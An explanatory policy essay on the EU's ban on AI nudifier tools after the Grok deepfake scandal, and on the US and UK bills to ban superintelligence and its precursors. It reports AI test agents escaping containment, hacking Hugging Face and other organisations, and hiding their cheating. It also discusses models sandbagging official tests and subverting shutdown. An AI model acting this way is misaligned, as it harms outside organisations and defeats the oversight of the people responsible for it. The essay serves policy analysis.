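In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that within days users were turning photographs of women and girls into realistic sexual images, including some that regulators considered child sexual abuse material. It cites an estimate of at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok helped to produce millions of non-consensual images.

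The Commission's spokesperson called the content "clearly illegal", but Article 5 did not mention it. Other laws dealt mainly with the people who made or shared such images and the platforms that hosted them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the new ban, thought the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He wanted to ban the technology behind the images instead of reprimanding platforms.

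Parliament already had a suitable bill to amend. On 19 November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal contained no new prohibitions, but members of Parliament agreed on 11 March 2026 to add one, and national governments accepted a version of it on 7 May. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The ban has applied since 2 December.

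The law therefore came seven months after the scandal, and the ban took effect just over eleven months after it. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools* claims that industry lobbying had endangered the ban, though this is a political group's account of its own success. The bill's other contents probably helped the ban pass. Companies wanted the high-risk rules postponed before they took effect on 2 August, and they would have lost that postponement if they had stalled the bill to stop the ban.

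The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, invented people or pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) uses fake pictures of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, in lingerie as an example of the problem, but a system that produced only pictures like these might well be lawful because of the last exclusion.

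A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images, regardless of consent. Police can still use such systems lawfully in investigations, and testers can try to make a system produce the material to check that its safeguards work.

A company breaks either ban if it markets a system for making the forbidden material. A general image generator is unlawful only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes, and if the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Such safeguards can include training the system to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and responding to reports of misuse. Users break either ban only if they make the material on purpose.

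The new ban on AI that undresses people in photographs works much like regulation for makers of general image generators, because they can comply by adding safeguards instead of stopping. The compliance guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* says that when a practice falls within Article 5, "the only compliant response is to stop", which is true of an app sold for undressing people.

The amending law also leaves companies free to develop the ability to generate such images. Sadia Berdaï, of Luxembourg's data protection authority, says the rules concern purpose and use, not the technology itself. Her description fits the text better than Lagodinsky's.

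Freely downloadable systems are harder to control. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Act's exemption for open-source software does not apply to Article 5. But a developer cannot add a filter to copies people have already downloaded, and the amending law requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. If a user retrains a downloaded system to remove its safeguards, the developer could argue that this was a significant technical change.

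Some campaigners think the ban requires too much of victims. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that victims have to show they are identifiable. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher, argues that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent. The law partly addresses Semenzin's concern, because an app intended for intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

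### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a startup that earns €2 million a year from an undressing app could be fined at most €140,000. Authorities can also remove a product from the EU market, according to Euronews (2026), which is probably the greater threat to a small app.

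Authorities have been able to enforce the bans in Article 5 since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them, and that responsibility for enforcement was spread across many national bodies. Some companies may have stopped the banned practices, but without cases nobody knows how courts will interpret terms such as "significant harm".

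When the new ban started, the Commission acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. The Commission had not yet finished its guidelines on the ban, and the draft was open for comment until 8 January 2027.

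The amending law gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. Grok appears to fall into both groups. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and, if the company refuses to cooperate, impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

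National authorities will instead be responsible for many small apps, and operators outside the EU will be hard to reach. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make abusive images harder to produce and to push large companies to consider better safeguards. This is realistic, since large companies have more to lose in Europe. App stores may also be able to remove apps from small operators that regulators cannot fine.

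### General-purpose models

Article 5 forbids particular uses and kinds of AI system, but it does not limit how capable an AI model may be. General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. Companies may develop and sell these models at any level of capability if they meet separate duties. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, though the rules are somewhat looser for open-source models.

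The Act adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, have it withdrawn or recalled, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would in effect ban one model from the European market, but the developer could still use it and sell it elsewhere.

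The Act also exempts national security work and, as Mobile World Live's *EU forges ahead with controversial AI laws* notes, most research and development done before a product reaches the market. Unlike the American and British bills against superintelligence, it does not prohibit anyone from developing a dangerous model.

The EU can add high-risk uses to the Act more easily than it can add bans. Lagodinsky told Euronews that the Commission can classify new technologies as risky without waiting for the legislative process. Adding a practice to Article 5 requires a new law, as it did after the Grok scandal. Parliament and the governments were able to agree quickly on that law because the victims were real people and few companies would defend an undressing app in public. A limit on the capability of general-purpose models would be much harder to pass because it would restrict products that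 European companies want to build and many other businesses want to use.

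## The campaign to ban superintelligence

The EU's AI Act sets no limit on how capable a model may become. Campaigners have wanted such a limit since March 2023, although at first they asked only for a pause.

### From a pause to a prohibition

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, such as human cloning and inherited gene editing. But hardly anyone was earning money from either of those, whereas AI companies already had millions of users. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused in response.

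Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones.

In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the decision. The ban is technically a moratorium, since it would end once both conditions were met. But it has no time limit, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 could have ended after six months even if nobody had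 learned anything. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

The 2025 statement also covered less, since it concerns only AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A lasting limit at GPT-4's level would have ruled out most of the leading models now on sale, because companies passed that level long ago. People who agreed on little else could sign the narrower statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the prince, Hinton (a pioneer of the field) and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed too. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures, far fewer than the 390,000 on the petitions against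 the slave trade in 1791–92.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 per cent said either that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever build it, and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The poll did not test the statement's exact words. It is decent evidence that Americans dislike the current race, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular law once opponents had told them its drawbacks.

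### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the agents were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

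At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had misconfigured. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited such incidents on 3 September, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, names Meta as a third company that had admitted such an incident.

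Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning about what the agents were trying to do, since nobody had asked them to attack those targets. He argues that a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He also wants every AI company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

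Poor security, an ordinary engineering failure, explains how the agents got out of their test environment, and better isolation would probably have prevented the break-ins. It does not explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. The incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably confine the systems they already have. They are much weaker evidence that a stronger system would kill everyone, because none of these systems was superintelligent and the damage was small. Axios notes that some critics regard talk of doom as another form of hype for the industry.

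Employees then added their own warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that even the developers of superintelligence think it "could kill us all" this decade. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he later told the BBC he expected many hacking incidents in 2027, some extremely severe. Several people who still work at AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might go very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome.

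The AI employees who speak out know the technology well, and some of them risk their careers by speaking. Their testimony is strongest on how their companies work now, because most of what they fear has not happened yet. The ship's carpenter who gave evidence to the Commons in 1791, by contrast, described what he had seen on slave ships.

### Prohibition or pacing

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the draft bill behind much of the lobbying in London and has shared another with congressional offices in Washington. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone, including AI for defence. A coalition of strong countries would ban it at home and then stop other countries from building it, through agreements,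 deterrence and the West's control over the chips needed for training. He does not want a global regulator.

Miotti overstates the case against slowing down, because extra years would reduce the danger if researchers used them to learn how to control superintelligent systems. His definition of superintelligence as AI that no human can control is also a problem, because a company that believes it can control its next model will deny that the ban applies.

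The companies propose to pace development instead. In September Amodei suggested placing independent evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

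He also outlined a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes. Developers would have to assess the risks of a leading model before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and accept outside tests and audits. After a large jump in capability, they would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, a delay meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Officials could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

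That last power could amount to a ban if officials were never satisfied with the safeguards. But Amodei's law would let training go ahead unless an official objected, whereas the 2025 statement would keep superintelligence illegal until developers had made their case for it. American drug trials work much like Amodei's law, since they may begin after thirty days if the FDA does nothing.

Sanders's office complained in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps. That complaint is now partly out of date, because OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models later that month, and Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days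 after training any model that advances the field before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it sold shares to the public. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in three months the year before. If the delay happened as described,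 it is a real concession, but it is far shorter than some critics think necessary.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They want companies to agree on limits to how smart AI can get, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that they think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match what people want.

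OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The measure is cheap and precise, but companies could compare scores only if they used the same text and allowed for the different ways their models split it into tokens. It also leaves out the tools and the other agents that a model works with, which mattered a great deal in the Hugging Face attack. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

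Critics such as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want a pause but would not rule out superintelligence for good. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country is not enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

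### The benefits at stake

Amodei argues for continuing to develop AI mainly because he believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If they are right about what AI can do, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

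The Future of Life Institute replies that people can have most of these benefits from AI tools that fall short of superintelligence. Such tools would be the substitute, as phosphorus sesquisulphide was for white phosphorus in matches. Nobody yet knows how many of the cures would need superintelligence, and the companies that predict them have a financial interest in selling AI. The objection is stronger against a pause on all advanced AI, which the Sanders bill would also impose, because that would delay systems that doctors and scientists could use soon.

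### Governments in London and Washington

The Trump administration has refused mandatory limits, mainly because it sees AI as a race against China. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Later that month he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. Miotti is encouraged by Vice President J.D. Vance, who told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but Vance's remark leaves the decision to the companies, as the administration's policy does.

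British campaigners have more support in Parliament than in government. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports that the MPs and peers came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

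By 30 November Burnham sounded much closer to the campaigners. The government's AI Security Institute had written to him that safety techniques had "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wants other countries to accept:

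- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. All four would regulate AI rather than ban it, since a company that met them could keep building more capable systems. However, a strict reading of the first would forbid a system that nobody could stop.

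The American bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes), Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Lotz (2026) also expected the balance of power in Washington to shift, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. On the first day of the new Congress, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a pause, regulation and a ban. But a majority is not enough to pass the bill, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto this one. Overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. Democrats are also unlikely to agree on a law that threatens developers with twenty years in prison.

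On the day of the midterms, American communities voted on about 45 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Landes reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. The Los Angeles Times cites a poll in which 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. These votes are little evidence of what people think about superintelligence, and a company that one town turns away may build in another. Still, people with different motives can support the same restriction. Some planters backed the slave trade Act of 1806 because it would hurt their competitors. Sanders and Bannon oppose both data centres and superintelligence.

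In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI "a national emergency" and said he would reintroduce the bill in January, which he must do because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he acknowledged AI's value in science and health care and conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced. He argued that Congress should act before anyone could be sure.

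## The American and British bills against superintelligence

Sanders proposes passing a law before anyone can be sure of the danger, so it would have to forbid something that does not yet exist. The law must define superintelligence clearly enough for a company to know in advance whether its next system is illegal, and for a prosecutor to prove it afterwards. The American and British bills define superintelligence differently, and both also restrict its precursors.

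### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the bill's two-part definition of superintelligence. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

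The first part sets a much lower bar than the campaign's 2025 statement, which covered only AI that outperforms all humans at nearly everything. The sponsors have also described their target differently. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office on systems that "surpass human intelligence", which excludes systems that only match it. In Grabien's clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that people cannot control it or turn it off. The summary's definition covers far more than Casar's, because a system could equal people at most office work and still have an off switch.

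The bill would also ban precursors to superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the introduced text lists six precursor characteristics, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Sanders's office also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability the bill would outlaw.

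Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits. Deployment includes a developer's internal use, so a company could not use a forbidden model for its own research. The ban on possession could apply to someone who had downloaded a model, and the ban on funding could apply to the developer's investors.

An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which according to Gizmodo means being forced to close and dissolve. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. An engineer who watched a model hack its way out of a test and kept training it could therefore be guilty without intending to build superintelligence.

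A separate pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Landes. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. The department would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

The department would have little to build on. The Associated Press reports that the existing American centre for testing AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. A president who dislikes regulation can often weaken it by leaving an agency short of staff. Under this bill, neglecting the department would prolong the pause, so even a president who wanted faster AI development would have a reason to set it up quickly, though he could also end the pause with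 weak rules.

### Sobel's bill

The published draft of the British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, predates the version Sobel introduced in September, so details may have changed. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost identical words from the introduced bill.

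Developing, deploying or operating such a system would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would normally order the model, its training data and the hardware destroyed. The law would also bind the British government, including its armed forces and intelligence services, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts national security.

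The draft treats computing power as a precursor that should be monitored. The home secretary could require major suppliers to record who buys it, how much they buy and why, but the draft doesn't limit the amount. It also lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering the training data, to avoid improving these skills.

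A developer who set out to improve one of the skills would commit the main offence, which carries a possible life sentence, because the draft treats this as helping to develop superintelligence. Good intentions would be no defence, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention allows work on anthrax to develop a vaccine.

A developer could also commit the offence through recklessness, which the draft defines broadly. If a model improves materially at one of the skills, the law presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence. The developer is then guilty if it failed to consider that risk properly and a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have done so. Someone who never thought about the risk could therefore face life in prison for what many lawyers would call negligence.

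Other parts of the draft need fixing. The clause that sets the fine for neglecting precautions cites the wrong subsection, which covers the home secretary's duty to review her own assessment. Another clause obliges her to give evidence that the precautions are no stricter than the threat requires. A developer could use that duty to challenge the rules in court, much as asbestos manufacturers used the words "least burdensome".

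Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without letting its developer watch. If a precursor skill was becoming a danger to national security, the home secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law.

The British draft applies only if a substantial part of the work is done in Britain. It would probably cover Google DeepMind's research in London even if the training was done on computers abroad, but not a model that OpenAI built entirely in the United States. The draft would therefore require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban, host or co-host a meeting of ministers every six months, and report to Parliament every year. The American bill would also make an international ban official policy and support it with export controls, but neither law could force other governments to agree.

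### Definitions by outcome, capability and compute

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by outcome. Sobel's earlier amendment did the same. Its definition, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

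A definition by outcome describes what people fear and doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, but it is hard to prove that a system meets it. Nobody can safely test whether an AI system could defeat the army, so a court would have to infer this from smaller tests, and the developer's experts would dispute the inference. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on how strong the authorities are. If the police bought better computer security, an illegal system could become legal without any change to the system.

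The British definition of superintelligence could also cover the wrong systems. It might include a modest AI program that did nothing except disable police control rooms, but exclude a system that outperformed every scientist in the world if there was no evidence that the system could overcome the state.

A definition by capability is easier to test because evaluators can give a model tasks and score the results. The American bill relies mainly on this approach, but it does not specify whether "human" performance means an average adult's or an expert's, or how many tasks make a "broad range". A model's score also depends on its tools and on how hard the evaluators try to bring out its abilities. A developer that wanted to stay legal could train its model to do badly on the official tests.

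Reason argues that the precursor ban covers existing AI. It cites the sponsors' announcement, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Both abilities are among the six forbidden traits.

The argument is stronger for hacking than for research, since the break-ins of 2026 showed that existing models can hack. The sponsors' press release is weak evidence of how a court would read the bill on research. The bill refers to automating "the process" of research and development, which could mean the whole process rather than some of its steps. If single steps counted, the bill would ban software that automatically adjusts training settings, which researchers have used for years.

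The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop today's leading systems, but they present the pause as temporary, while the precursor ban has no end date. If Reason's reading is right, a company could wait for the department to open and then find its old product permanently illegal. The company could ask the department to supervise the removal of the forbidden trait, but a model uses much the same skills to break into a computer as to find and repair faults in software.

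A definition based on compute avoids most arguments about what a model can do. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and officials can check that number against the chips the developer used. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens in the training data. The table applies this formula to three models whose developers published these figures. The DeepSeek-V3 estimate includes only the parameters used for each token.

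| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 0.33 |

The American pause would cover the Llama model, which used almost four times the threshold, but not DeepSeek-V3, which used a third of it. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that its base model beat Llama's on most of the tests it tried. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in early 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also above the threshold.

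A fixed threshold will cover a smaller and smaller share of dangerous systems as training becomes more efficient. It also misses improvements made after training, such as giving a model more time on each problem or running many copies together. Congress could lower the threshold, but that would cover more harmless systems.

The EU sets its threshold at the same figure, but a developer it classifies wrongly only has to do some unnecessary testing, whereas the same mistake under the American bill would stop the developer's work.

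Both bills combine the three approaches. The second part of the American definition is an outcome, and the British draft uses capability for its precursor skills and compute for its monitoring. Combining approaches makes either law harder to evade, since a system that passes one test may fail another. A company also has to pass every test, so the broadest one largely determines how much each law forbids.

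### A narrower ban on self-improvement

METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November that Anthropic's progress at well-specified tasks had doubled in speed. According to Reason, METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

Suppose the earlier speed was 1 and the new speed is 2. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, progress without it would have been slower than 1.5, so AI made the work more than a third faster. If AI accounts for all of the increase, it doubled the speed. A jury could reasonably disagree about whether a third is enough to "greatly accelerate" research, though doubling the speed probably would be enough.

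METR's estimate suggests that the first forbidden trait in the American bill is close to describing how at least one leading company already works. The estimate does not show that AI runs the research, because much of research is deciding what to try, and the estimate is about well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers that are easy to check.

The day after METR's report, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

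ControlAI's British draft comes closer to what a skinny bill would need. It prohibits work aimed at letting AI systems carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" with material autonomy. A system has material autonomy if it sets or materially influences the goals or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. An engineer could therefore use AI to write code for an experiment she had approved, but she could not let it choose the next experiment, design it and start the training without asking anyone.

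A company could comply by having one employee approve hundreds of proposals a day. For the precursor skills, the draft says that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but the clause on research has no such wording. A skinny bill should include it. Even then, inspectors would have to judge how carefully people had considered each proposal, which is much harder than counting chips.

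The narrower ban would still be easier to defend than the full bill, because it deals with something companies are doing now and leaves them free to sell the models they already have. It would not stop people from building superintelligence themselves, though it would probably take them longer.

### Constitutional objections in the United States

American courts can strike down an Act of Congress, and Landes notes that a ban on superintelligence would need a definition that survives constitutional scrutiny. British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament conflicts with human rights, but they cannot strike it down.

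Under the Fifth Amendment, a criminal law is invalid if it is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how dangerous it was. A prosecutor who claimed that an unlisted trait "could lead to" superintelligence would be asking a jury to make a similar guess.

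But the Court also said it did not generally object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. The six listed traits are more definite than the words "could lead to", and the new department could define them further through published tests. Vagueness is a serious objection to parts of the bill, but Congress could remove most of the vagueness with better drafting.

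Free speech is a weaker objection. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before he published encryption code. The court later withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

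A ban on training a dangerous model also targets what the model does, and nobody can read its billions of parameters as an argument or a story. Developers would have a better case if prosecutors used the ban against a scientist who had only published a paper on training methods.

Companies might also demand compensation, since the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The closest precedent is probably *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Kansas had banned brewing in the 1880s, which made Peter Mugler's brewery nearly worthless. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had only forbidden him to use his property in a way that harmed the public.

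Later decisions added limits. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that the government must usually pay when a rule removes all the value of land, but it warned owners of goods that new rules might make their property worthless. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, in that case raisins. An AI company that had to stop training would therefore probably receive nothing, particularly because its chips would still have other uses. If the government took the chips for itself, it would have to pay.

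Congress could also choose to pay companies in order to win votes, as Parliament paid slave owners in 1833. Neither sponsor has proposed this.

### The data centre moratorium

Sanders had already introduced a bill in March that does not require a definition of superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including those already half built.

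A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cools its hardware with liquid. A large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would qualify under the second test even if it never ran an AI model.

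Twenty megawatts is enough to train a large model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and its share of the other equipment, so the site could run about 14,000 of them. At a realistic 40 per cent of its top speed, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they would reach the 10²⁵ operations that trigger the pause in Sanders's other bill after

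10²⁵ ÷ (14,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 million seconds,

or about three weeks.

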